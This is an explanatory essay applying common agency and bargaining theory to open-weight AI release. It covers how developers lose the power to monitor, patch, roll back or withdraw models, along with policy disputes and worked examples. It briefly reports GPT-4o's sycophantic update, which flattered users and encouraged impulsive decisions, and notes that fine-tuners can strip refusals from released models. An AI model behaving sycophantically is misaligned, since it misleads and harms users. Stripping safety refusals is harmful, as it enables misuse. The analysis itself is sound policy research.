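# Open-weight release and the end of the developer firm's role as agent

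## The developer firm as agent, and what open-weight release takes away

Open-weight release means publishing a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them. Anyone with the weights, the code that runs the model and enough hardware can then use it without asking the organisation that made it. Some companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, keep their weights private and sell access through their own servers. Others, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has done both.

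Many accounts of whom an AI system serves treat the company as an intermediary. Customers, regulators, investors and the public all want something from the model, but only the company can retrain it, so they press the company. Once the weights are public, the company can still give way to pressure, but doing so doesn't change the copies people have downloaded.

### Principals, agents and a hosted model

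An agent is a party that chooses an action. A principal is a party on whose behalf, or under whose influence, the agent acts. For example, someone who sells a house through an estate agent is a principal. The seller wants a high price, the estate agent does the work, and the seller sees only part of it.

The legal definition of agency is narrower than the economic one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes common-law agency as a consensual relationship between persons, in which the principal agrees that the agent may affect the principal's legal relations, on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's right of control. A regulator is the company's principal in the economic sense, because the company adjusts its conduct to what the regulator can do to it. It is not a principal in the legal sense, because it has not engaged the company and the company does not act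 in its name.

Common agency, which economists have modeled formally, is a situation in which several principals separately try to influence one agent. Each principal brings its own rewards or threats rather than agreeing with the others on a joint instruction, and the agent decides how to respond to all of them together.

Suppose a developer firm (the organisation that trained the model and decided how to release it) sells a chatbot as a hosted model, which users reach through the company's servers without receiving the weights. Business customers pay for a model that finishes tasks and seldom refuses. A regulator threatens a fine if the chatbot gives dangerous advice to children. Investors want growth, so they want a model that people keep using. The customer who wants fewer refusals and the regulator who wants more may never meet, but their demands apply to the same set of weights, and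 the firm decides how to set them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the firm rates them using several reward signals, then updates the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the firm's published description of intended behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model, so when a firm raises the weight on what users like, it gives one principal, the users, more influence.

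### The firm and the model are different agents

Part of the literature treats the model itself as the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes the user as principal and asks whether a model can meet the duty of loyalty, under which all benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal. It finds a conflict where the company behind the model has imposed its own definition of harmlessness. It also describes a specification with a chain of command, in which the model obeys the deploying platform first, then the developer who builds a product on that platform, then the user. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also treats the AI system as the agent, and notes that a popular system may have thousands or millions of principals, so getting informed consent from all of them would be highly impractical if not impossible.

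For a hosted model, switching between the two usages does little harm. The firm trains the model, runs it and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, so anyone who influences the firm can also change how the model behaves.

After an open-weight release, the model still takes instructions, so it still has principals, but someone else now writes the system prompt and may retrain the model to obey a different chain of command. An analysis that treats the model as the agent can often still be used with a new party at the top of that chain, but one that relies on the firm to turn outside pressure into model behaviour fails because the firm no longer has that role.

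### Who has the model afterwards

A holder is anyone who has a copy of the weights. A fine-tuner is a holder who trains the model further, which changes its behaviour and produces a derivative model. A host is a company that runs a released model as a service, or a site that distributes its weights, such as Hugging Face. A host that runs the model can monitor its own users and refuse to serve them, much as the developer firm could before release. The developer firm may also be a host, and it keeps all its old powers over that service.

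The weights that the holder receives contain the developer's trained-in defaults, which are behaviours the model shows until someone changes them. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon is one example. A filter that scans requests before they reach the model is separate software, so it is not a trained-in default, and a holder can leave it out.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places release options on a scale from models no outsider can access, through access by app or by code, to full publication of weights, data and training code without restrictions on use. Most publicly released models fall in between, with public weights and private training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition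 of open source AI requires. A firm's control over a model's behaviour depends on whether it has released the weights. Some companies let paying customers change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it through the company's servers, but the company can still inspect the changed copy and switch it off.

### The powers that end

A developer firm has at least six powers over a hosted model. It has none of them over downloaded copies, though in three cases it keeps a weaker substitute.

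| Power | With a hosted model | With copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Observe use | The firm monitors requests for signs of misuse | Ends: the holder runs the model out of the firm's sight |
| Refuse customers | The firm checks who they are and closes accounts | Ends: anyone with a copy can run it or pass it on |
| Enforce terms | The firm spots a breach and cuts the user off | The firm can attach terms to the release, but cannot watch for breaches or cut anyone off |
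| Patch | The firm changes the model, its filters or its system prompt for everyone at once | The firm can publish a corrected version, and each holder decides whether to use it |
| Roll back | The firm restores an earlier version | Ends: the holder keeps whichever version the holder prefers |
| Withdraw | The firm stops the service | The firm can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, while existing copies go on working |

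*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) covers most of these losses and adds that the supply chain becomes more complicated. Many parties modify and redistribute an open-weight model, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm.

The substitutes have some value. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted. Many holders are not hostile and will install an update that improves the model. But the firm can now only propose changes that it could previously make itself.

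Whether this counts as a loss depends on one's point of view. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the developer's options for monitoring misuse, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently" on release. It also counts as a benefit that open weights give users a dependable base which providers cannot change or deprecate. If a hospital builds its record-keeping around a downloaded model, the developer has no access to that copy, so the hospital can rely on it staying the same but cannot rely on the developer to repair it.

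### A rollback and a release without one

OpenAI used several of these powers within a few days in April 2025. On Thursday 24 April it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished on Friday. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which reduced the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These changes to the default model applied to all ChatGPT users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

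The fault itself had come from the firm's dealings with its principals. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Before launch, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgement. Customers' ratings pushed the model towards flattery and their feedback after launch helped to push it back, in both cases because the firm was there to act on what they said.

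On 5 August of the same year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, together with a usage policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get round their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. The models follow OpenAI's safety policies by default, but other parties will make their own decisions about the systems they build. Casper and colleagues, who contrast this release with the GPT-4o rollback, counted more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face.

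The comparison is about what OpenAI could do in each case, and it holds even if gpt-oss-120b had no fault as bad as GPT-4o's. If people who had downloaded the model had found the same flattery in it that autumn, OpenAI could only have published a better version alongside the old one and urged them to switch. Knowing this, OpenAI did some of its work before release. It fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cyber harm, as an attacker might, using its own training tools, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the level that its safety framework calls High capability. Such a test can inform the decision to release a model but can't correct that decision afterwards.

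### Open weights in late 2026

At the beginning of December 2026, the most capable open-weight model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that its weights reached Hugging Face in early November. The leading American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December and compared with rivals including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. In May, the research group Epoch AI used a different index and found that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap looks wider for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it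 at six to seven months in October, and AISI had measured four to seven in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag also varies with the test used. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on those with private questions. All these figures count from the closed model's public release, so they leave out any time a laboratory kept it to itself. The lag is roughly the period during which a developer firm still stands between a capability and the people who want to use it.

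### Agreement on the loss, disagreement on what follows

In July 2026 a public dispute arose over the loss of control, which neither side denied. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, prompted the dispute. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

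On 24 July twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed later. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, create competition, and free customers from dependence on a single provider. On safety, they contend that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, that a wide community will find and fix flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which may go wrong in ways no outsider can detect.

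Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and did not sign the letter, replied three days later. In Anthropic's statement, he makes the same point about control in stronger terms, saying that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Yet he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and does not ask for a ban. He observes that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not affect criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He accepts the letter's points about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but rejects the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus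 into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute even in the best case. He therefore wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which holders run their models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The two sides' agreement about control is more credible because the signatories had reason to play the point down. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more, and neither document includes a measurement of this. The answer may well be different for software, where a defender can sometimes ship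 a fix within days, than for disease.

They also differ on when safety work should happen. The letter relies largely on what holders will do after release, when many people can examine and repair the model. Anthropic's proposal applies before release, while a regulator still has a firm to instruct. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, fully accepts the loss of control and still favours publication. He grants that a downloaded model has no "kill switch" and argues that the United States should therefore lead in building safer open models, because otherwise the world will run on Chinese ones.

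Moonshot's handling of K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer can still influence a model it will soon lose control of. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company cut hacking material from the training data before it published the weights. If the effect of such a choice lasts, pressure on the firm before release also affects copies that the firm will never see. If a fine-tuner can easily undo it, the pressure affects only the copies whose holders leave the model alone. This leaves open which analyses of AI systems with several principals fail once the developer firm can no longer act on the model, and how much influence the firm keeps over copies that belong to other people.

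## Common agency theory and the assumptions that fail after release

The formal theory of common agency grew out of two 1986 papers by the same pair of economists. One covers principals who cannot see what the agent does, and the other covers principals who can and who bid against each other for the action they want. Both papers assume a decision-maker whom every principal can reach. With a hosted model, the developer firm fills that role, so one can check which of the theory's assumptions still hold once the firm has published the weights.

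### An agent whose effort nobody sees

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, describe one agent and several principals who care only about their expected earnings. Each principal announces a reward scheme, which lists a payment to the agent for every possible outcome. The principals announce their schemes simultaneously, without consulting each other. The agent looks at all the schemes and then either chooses an action or declines to take part. The action determines how likely each outcome is. Nobody else sees the action, but every principal sees the outcome and pays what it promised.

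Safety testing fits common agency theory. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer firm has tested a hosted model carefully, but they can see whether a scandal follows. A regulator might threaten a fine if there is one, and a large customer might promise to renew its contract if there isn't. The firm weighs these incentives together when it decides how much testing to do.

The agent cares only about the total it gets for each outcome, not about who pays, so any principal can cancel the others' offers by making the opposite offers itself and then set whatever total it likes. If a cheaper total would get the same action, a principal would switch to it, but in equilibrium no principal wants to change its scheme given the others' offers. Bernheim and Whinston therefore conclude that the combined schemes always get the agent's action at the lowest possible cost.

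The principals may still induce the wrong action. In the standard model, principals who act separately can match what they would achieve by cooperating if the agent doesn't mind risk, doesn't care which action it takes, or already prefers the action that is best for the principals as a group. Otherwise, as long as the agent's response changes smoothly with the rewards, they do worse. If the action is a level of effort, and more effort requires steeper rewards, the agent works too little, because each of J principals counts only 1/J of the gain from extra effort but the whole of the extra cost of inducing it. If five principals all want a firm to test more, for example, each weighs a fifth of the benefit against the full cost.

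Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) found a related problem in lobbying, where a policy-maker's effort on a reform is hidden. Separate lobbies can reach an efficient result only if the policy-maker pays any group that the reform hurts. If only the lobbies can make payments, the only equilibrium is inefficient. Developer firms don't usually compensate customers whom a cautious model annoys, so they probably face the same problem.

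One remedy that Bernheim and Whinston propose is a risk-neutral intermediary who takes the principals' offers and makes a single offer to the agent. The result is as good as if the principals had cooperated, provided they can't deal with the agent directly. If the model is treated as the agent, a firm that hosts it is roughly such an intermediary between its customers and the model. The parallel is loose, because a model doesn't work for payment, but publishing the weights gives every customer the direct access that the arrangement rules out.

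The set-up also lets any principal veto the agent's participation, whatever the others offer, by demanding so much money that the agent prefers to decline. Bernheim and Whinston remark that they could easily reformulate their results without this assumption, so losing the veto alone would not invalidate the theory.

### Bidding for an action that everyone sees

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents a model without hidden action. Each principal knows what the others want and offers the agent a menu of payments, one for each action the agent might take. The agent chooses the action for which the total payment minus the agent's own cost is largest. The paper's examples include contractors who bid for parts of a government building project and interest groups that offer a politician favours.

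Such bidding can lead to an inefficient outcome. Suppose a seller has an object in two pieces. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5 and both together at 8. Bidder B values them at 5, 6 and 7. The best arrangement gives A the first piece and B the second, for a combined value of 12. But if each bidder expects the other to bid only for the whole object, neither has a reason to bid for a single piece. A then buys both pieces for 7. They are worth 8 to A, which is 4 less than the best arrangement would yield.

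To find equilibria without this defect, Bernheim and Whinston look at truthful payment schedules, which mirror the principal's own gains and losses. If moving from one action to another is worth 3 to the principal, its offer rises by 3, except that an offer can't fall below zero. A truthful principal is therefore equally well off under every action for which it offers a positive payment. Whatever the other principals do, a principal can always do as well with a truthful schedule as with any other. In an equilibrium where all the schedules are truthful, the agent takes the action with the highest joint payoff for the agent and the principals together. These equilibria also survive private talks among the principals, since no group of them can find a better deal that its own members would stick to.

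This result assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a principal however much it has already paid. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) remove this assumption in *Common Agency and Coordination*. In their version, a truthful payment is a compensating variation, the sum that leaves the principal as well off after a change as before it. Truthful bidding still leads to an efficient action, meaning that no feasible alternative would help one player without hurting another.

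For the case where everybody's preferences are linear in money, Dixit and colleagues give a formula. The agent picks the action a that maximises

Γ(a)/γ + Σ ωᵢ(a)/κᵢ

where Γ(a) is the agent's own benefit from the action, γ is the value of a unit of money to the agent, ωᵢ(a) is principal i's benefit, and κᵢ is what a unit of payment costs that principal. A principal who finds it costly to reward the agent gets less weight in the decision.

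Efficiency here counts only the gains and losses of the firm and its principals. People whom a chatbot defames, for instance, may have no way to reward or punish the firm, so the bidding ignores their losses unless the firm or one of its principals cares about them. Players can also do badly under an efficient result. When Dixit and colleagues apply the theory to lobbies that compete for cash transfers from a government, the government keeps the whole surplus even if there are only two lobbies. The lobbies would all gain if they stopped lobbying together, but none wants to stop alone.

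Boultzis (2020), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, describes truthful equilibria as probably the most popular kind in this literature and easy to calculate. The experimental evidence for them is poor. Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001), in *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying*, compared them with what they call natural equilibria, in which each principal offers money for at most one action. When subjects played a game for which the two theories predicted different results, the natural prediction held in 65% of the matches and the truthful one in less than 5%.

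Martimort and Stole (2024), in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information*, study an agent who knows something the principals don't, such as a firm that alone knows what a restriction would cost it. Each principal then trims its offer to avoid overpaying, ignoring the effect on the others, and the result is generally no longer efficient. The efficient outcome is therefore a benchmark for what a firm with several principals could deliver, and real firms will often fall short of it.

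### Whether the agent can refuse a principal

Bernheim and Whinston distinguish two ways an agent comes to have several principals. In delegated common agency, the principals choose to hand a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they share a sales broker. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already holds the decision and the parties it affects try to influence it, as state and federal governments do when they tax the same company.

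Later work connects the distinction with the agent's right to refuse. In *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria*, Martimort and Stole (2001) compare two games, each with two principals. In the intrinsic game the agent must accept both contracts or neither, while in the delegated game it may also accept just one. They find that any equilibrium output of the intrinsic game can also arise in equilibrium in the delegated game, although the players divide the gains differently.

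A developer firm that hosts a model is in both situations at once. It can turn down one customer and keep the rest, but it can't reject a country's regulator and go on doing business there. The veto therefore belongs mostly to regulators, because a ruinous demand from one forces the firm to leave that market.

Customers of a hosted model have in effect delegated the choice of restrictions to the firm. In discussing delegation, Bernheim and Whinston observe that a principal whom the agent rejects takes its own set of choices with it, and may hire another agent or decide for itself. Customers who leave a hosted service can't take the model with them, but after an open-weight release they can, without waiting for the firm to reject them. The regulator still has power over the firm, but the firm no longer makes the decision that the regulator wanted to influence.

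### Which assumptions survive

The theory's application to a developer firm rests on five assumptions. Release affects them unequally.

| Assumption | Hosted model | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| A single chooser | Holds: the firm sets the restrictions for all users | Fails: each holder sets the restrictions on its own copy |
| A continuing action | Holds: the firm can respond to new pressure by changing the model | Fails: the firm has already acted, and nothing it does now changes the copies |
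| Observable outcomes | Holds in part: the firm sees how people use the model, and outsiders see public failures | Weakens: people may see a harm without knowing which model or holder caused it |
| Rewards that depend on outcomes | Holds: fines and contract renewals can follow the model's record | Holds for the firm's money but not for the copies: a court may still fine the firm, which can't alter them |
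| A veto | Holds for a regulator that can close the service, seldom for a customer | Fails for the copies, though a regulator may be able to forbid a release beforehand |

The most damaging change after release is the loss of a single agent who chooses for all the principals. The efficiency results depend on one agent weighing all the offers together and giving up a little of what one principal wants when another gains more. Someone who runs a model privately has no reason to weigh the interests of people who can't reach it.

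In both 1986 papers, the agent acts only once, after seeing the offers, so the theory fits a firm that is about to publish its weights. It no longer fits a month after release, when a regulator makes a new demand and expects the firm to respond.

Even before release, no principal could observe everything the firm did. A customer sees the product and a regulator sees incident reports, so each can base its rewards on only part of the firm's conduct. Boultzis describes this situation as private common agency. Release makes the problem worse. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, notes that misuse is harder to trace when the weights are open. If investigators can't connect a harm with a particular holder, the threat of a fine does little to make that holder careful.

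Rewards that depend on outcomes still have some effect if they are in place before release. A law that makes developers pay for later misuse may lead a firm to test more, remove dangerous training data or keep the weights private. If a legislature passes the law a year after release, it has no effect on the copies already distributed, although it may affect the firm's next model.

### A restriction level between 0 and 1

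An invented example shows how much can depend on having a single party make the choice. Let a be the level of restriction on a model, from 0, where the model refuses nothing, to 1, where it refuses anything that looks at all risky. Customers prefer 0.2 and lose 10(a − 0.2)² at any other level. A public authority prefers 0.8 and loses 30(a − 0.8)². The firm that hosts the model has no preference of its own and chooses the level that brings it the highest payments.

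With truthful bidding the firm picks the level that minimises the two losses combined. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

20(a − 0.2) + 60(a − 0.8) = 0

and so a = 0.65. Customers lose 10 × 0.45² = 2.025 and the authority loses 30 × 0.15² = 0.675, for a total of 2.7. The result lies nearer to the authority's ideal because the authority minds a given departure from its ideal three times as much.

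The payments follow from a result in the paper on menu auctions. With two principals and an indifferent agent, each principal pays the agent an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the other. Without customers, the firm would choose 0.8 and the authority would lose nothing, so the customers pay for the authority's whole loss of 0.675. The authority likewise pays 2.025, and the firm collects 2.7. The payment schedules are 2.7 − 10(a − 0.2)² for the customers and 2.7 − 30(a − 0.8)² for the authority, each with a minimum payment of zero. No other level would bring the firm more than 2.7.

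Authorities usually threaten companies with fines rather than pay them to be careful, but Bernheim and Whinston's model can represent both. It allows offers to be negative down to some floor, and they prove that the game is strategically the same when each offer is measured from its floor. A fine that the authority waives therefore works like a payment.

Now suppose the firm publishes the weights and customers can change the restrictions for free. They set a = 0.2 and lose nothing, while the authority loses 30 × 0.6² = 10.8. Compared with the hosted model, the authority's loss has risen by 10.125 and the customers' has fallen by 2.025. Before the release, the authority would therefore have paid up to 10.125 to prevent it, and the customers up to 2.025 to obtain it. Release raises the combined loss by 8.1, so it leaves the parties better off as a group only if it brings other benefits worth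 more than that.

Those benefits may include the wider access that the signatories of Nvidia's letter stress. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a game between a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model, and it includes a benefit to the developer itself. A regulator first decides how open a model must be to earn legal exemptions, and the developer then chooses how open to make its model. If the model counts as open, the developer receives a payoff equal to a fixed fraction of the model's performance, which represents a gain in reputation. This payoff is separate from any revenue that a developer and a fine-tuner might bargain over.

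The figure of 8.1 depends heavily on the assumptions, as three variations show.

| Case | Hosted level | Total loss when hosted | Total loss after release | Other benefits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.65 | 2.7 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| Customers' weight is 30 and the authority's is 10 | 0.35 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Each principal bids only for its favourite level | 0.80 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
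| The authority's weight doubles to 60 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 21.6 | 18.5 |

If customers care more than the authority does, release does little harm, and fairly modest benefits would justify it. When each principal bids only for its favourite level, the result is a natural equilibrium, the kind that matched laboratory results well. The authority outbids the customers and gets its favourite level. This is worse than the truthful result but still much better than release, so the argument for a single chooser doesn't depend on truthful bidding.

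The doubled weight could represent a case where an authority discovers, a year after launch, that the harm is twice as great as it had thought. The authority would raise its offer, which would move the hosted model from 0.65 to about 0.71. Downloaded copies would stay at 0.2.

All these cases assume that customers have no other model. If they can already download an equally good one and set it to 0.2, a hosted service can't hold them at 0.65, and publishing another set of weights changes little. OpenAI made a similar argument about gpt-oss-120b. After fine-tuning the model for harm, it found that on most biological tests at least one existing open model came close to matching it without such tuning. The example therefore fits a firm well ahead of the open models, and fits less well as they catch up.

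### The last decision that principals can influence

Principals can also bid on the firm's decision to publish. Let B be the firm's private gain from release, such as reputation or a larger market for its other products, and add release to the menu alongside the hosted levels. If B is below 8.1, truthful bidding keeps the model hosted at 0.65, but the authority pays more than before. If B is 5, for example, the authority has to cover both the 5 that the firm forgoes and the 2.025 by which customers would raise their offer for a release. Its payment rises from 2.025 to 7.025, and the firm's income rises from 2.7 to 7.7.

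A firm can profit from being able to release a model even if it never does. When B reaches 8.1, the authority is paying the firm 10.125, the most that preventing release is worth to it. If B is any higher, the firm releases the model. In this example, replacing the payment with a legal fine of 10.125 for release would leave the threshold at 8.1, but the firm would bear the cost of withholding the model instead of the authority.

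Influence through the firm is therefore strongest just before publication. Principals can press it to delay, publish a weaker model or train in different defaults. They can also ask for conditions on access. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a download page that records each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy. Such a page lets the developer set terms at download but doesn't let it monitor how the model is used afterwards.

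A trained-in default may last longer. If the released model starts at 0.65, customers change it only when doing so costs them less than the 2.025 they lose by leaving it alone. A developer that could make the change expensive enough would preserve the hosted outcome without controlling the copies. But one fine-tuner can make the change and publish a derivative model for everyone else to download. The default is therefore protected only by the cost to the most capable fine-tuner who is willing to share, and by the difficulty of finding and trusting that fine-tuner's version.

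Most developers also expect to release another model, so the relationship is a repeated game in which a regulator or customer can use the next release to reward or punish the firm for the last one. *Dynamic common agency* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2003) extends the theory to an agent and principals who meet over time and all have the same information, and establishes when truthful bidding remains efficient. Its results give some reason to hope that the prospect of future business can discipline a firm that has lost control of its earlier models, though that prospect matters little to a firm that is about to close or stop making models.

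Open-weight release also changes the later rounds, because the old copies remain available. Suppose customers already have a free model with strictness set at 0.2, and the firm offers a better one as a hosted service at 0.65. Ignoring payments, customers will accept the stricter service only if the improvement is worth at least 2.025 to them. If it is worth only 0.9, they will accept nothing stricter than 0.5. Each release limits what principals can get from the firm next time, unless the firm keeps improving its models quickly.

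A release can also affect people who never use the model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) examines a game in which two traders each choose an AI model to act for them and a regulator sets the market's rules. A new model can change the traders' bargaining positions just by being available, and this can change which rule the regulator prefers. A rule chosen in response to one release may therefore no longer be the regulator's preferred rule after the next.

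The order in which principals make their offers also matters. In both 1986 papers the offers are simultaneous, but in practice a regulator may publish its rules long before customers sign contracts. In *Sequential Common Agency*, Prat and Rustichini let the principals announce their offers in turn and find that every equilibrium is then efficient. In the equilibria they consider most likely, the principals do better than under simultaneous truthful bidding and the agent does worse. A developer firm therefore has some reason to prefer that its regulator and customers make their offers at the same time.

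### When a host or holder becomes the common agent

Common agency theory still applies after release in many commercial cases, but with a new agent. Someone decides how each copy of the model behaves, and that person may have customers and regulators too. For example, a company that downloads a model and builds a legal assistant on it chooses one set of restrictions for all its clients. The clients can leave, the regulator can fine the company, and the company can quickly change the assistant. The company is a common agent in the same sense as the original developer was, though only for its own product.

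A host or other holder of the weights can take over the developer's role as agent only if its decision governs what several people get and it can still change that decision. At least two parties must be able to reward or punish it for what it does, and its users must find it hard to leave. In the example, again ignoring payments, users will accept 0.65 only if they would lose more than 2.025 by moving elsewhere. A person who runs a model on a home computer for private use doesn't meet these conditions. That person is both the decision-maker and the user, and an authority that can't see the use has little to base a reward or penalty on.

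A site that only distributes weights is a common agent for a different action, choosing which models to list. Model makers, users and governments may all press it over that choice, and it can remove a listing, but it doesn't set the restrictions on copies that people have already downloaded. Treating it as the developer's successor would wrongly assume that it controls how the models behave.

Even where hosts do qualify, there will usually be several. Prat and Rustichini (2003), in *Games Played Through Agents*, analyse games in which many principals each offer payments to many agents, with each payment depending only on that agent's own action. They find a kind of inefficiency that can't occur with one agent or one principal, and show that an efficient equilibrium exists only under certain conditions. An authority that negotiates separately with ten hosts therefore can't assume it will get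 the result it would have reached with the developer.

How much this matters depends partly on how concentrated hosting is. Suppose 80% of use goes through one host, which settles at 0.65, and the rest runs on private copies at 0.2. If losses are proportional to use, the total is 0.8 × 2.7 + 0.2 × 10.8 = 4.32. That is only 1.62 worse than with the original developer in charge, so the host removes most of the damage from release. But losses may not be proportional to use, because the people who would cause the most harm are also likely to be the most eager to run their own copies. In that case, a host with 80% of the traffic could remove very little of the authority's loss.

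## Bargaining between developer and fine-tuner when no contract is needed

A company that downloads a model and adapts it for its own customers owes the developer nothing unless the licence says otherwise. Bargaining theory is more useful here than common agency theory because it covers two firms that each do part of the work and have to settle who gets the revenue. Common agency theory is about how principals steer an agent that already exists, so it doesn't explain why a firm would spend heavily on a model that others can use for free, or how good a model it would build.

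### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe a game between a developer and a specialist, a firm that adapts the developer's general-purpose model to one field such as law or medicine. They first agree on d, the developer's share of the revenue, which is between 0 and 1. If they can't agree, both earn nothing. If they do, the developer pays to build a model with base performance b. The specialist then pays to raise performance to q and sells the result for revenue equal to q.

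A contributor is a specialist who improves the model before selling it, a free-rider sells it unchanged but in this game still pays the developer its share, and an abstainer stays out of the deal. Laufer and colleagues show that two comparisons, both made at the point where the specialist has done no work, usually determine its choice. The first is whether its share of the revenue would cover its costs, and the second is whether a little extra effort would bring in more than it costs. A specialist contributes if both are true, free-rides if only the first is true, and abstains if neither is true. If only the second is true, it contributes only when some amount of effort makes the whole project profitable.

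Free download makes it easier for a company to cover its fixed costs. Suppose a company could earn 10 by selling an unmodified model to dentists, has fixed costs of 6 for privacy compliance, and would gain nothing from further tuning. If it must give the developer half the revenue, it stays out of the market because the remaining 5 would not cover its costs. If the model is free, it keeps all 10 and enters. Releasing a given model therefore brings in companies that a revenue share would have kept out, but the developer might not build the same model if it expects no share.

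### Half shares, free downloads and an outside reward

The game has a simple solution when costs are quadratic, with a base of b costing the developer b² and an improvement of x costing the specialist x². Each extra unit of performance earns the specialist 1 − d, so the specialist keeps improving the model until the marginal cost, 2x, equals 1 − d. It therefore adds (1 − d)/2, whatever base it starts from. By the same reasoning, the developer builds a base of d/2.

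If the developer and fine-tuner split the revenue equally, the base model's performance is 0.25 and the final performance is 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and earns 0.1875. With equal costs, this split gives the highest combined earnings. It is a benchmark, like truthful equilibrium in common agency, and real firms may settle on a different split.

A free download is the same game with d = 0, so the developer gains nothing from performance and builds nothing. The specialist produces the 0.5 alone. Performance is no lower than before, but combined earnings fall from 0.375 to 0.25 because costs rise steeply when one party does all the work.

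Developers do publish weights, so they presumably expect some reward from outside the contract. The original game has no such reward. To add one, suppose the developer receives 0.2 for each unit of final performance, perhaps through a better reputation or more business for its other products.

| Arrangement | Base | Final performance | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (d = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
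| Free download (d = 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Free download with an outside reward of 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The total in the last row includes 0.12 from outside the two firms, so it doesn't show that free release creates more value than a contract. Without that money, the firms' combined earnings would be 0.34, less than the 0.375 they earn with equal shares. The developer would need an outside reward of about 0.32 per unit to do as well as under the contract. That is less than the half share it gives up, because a specialist who keeps all the revenue puts in more work.

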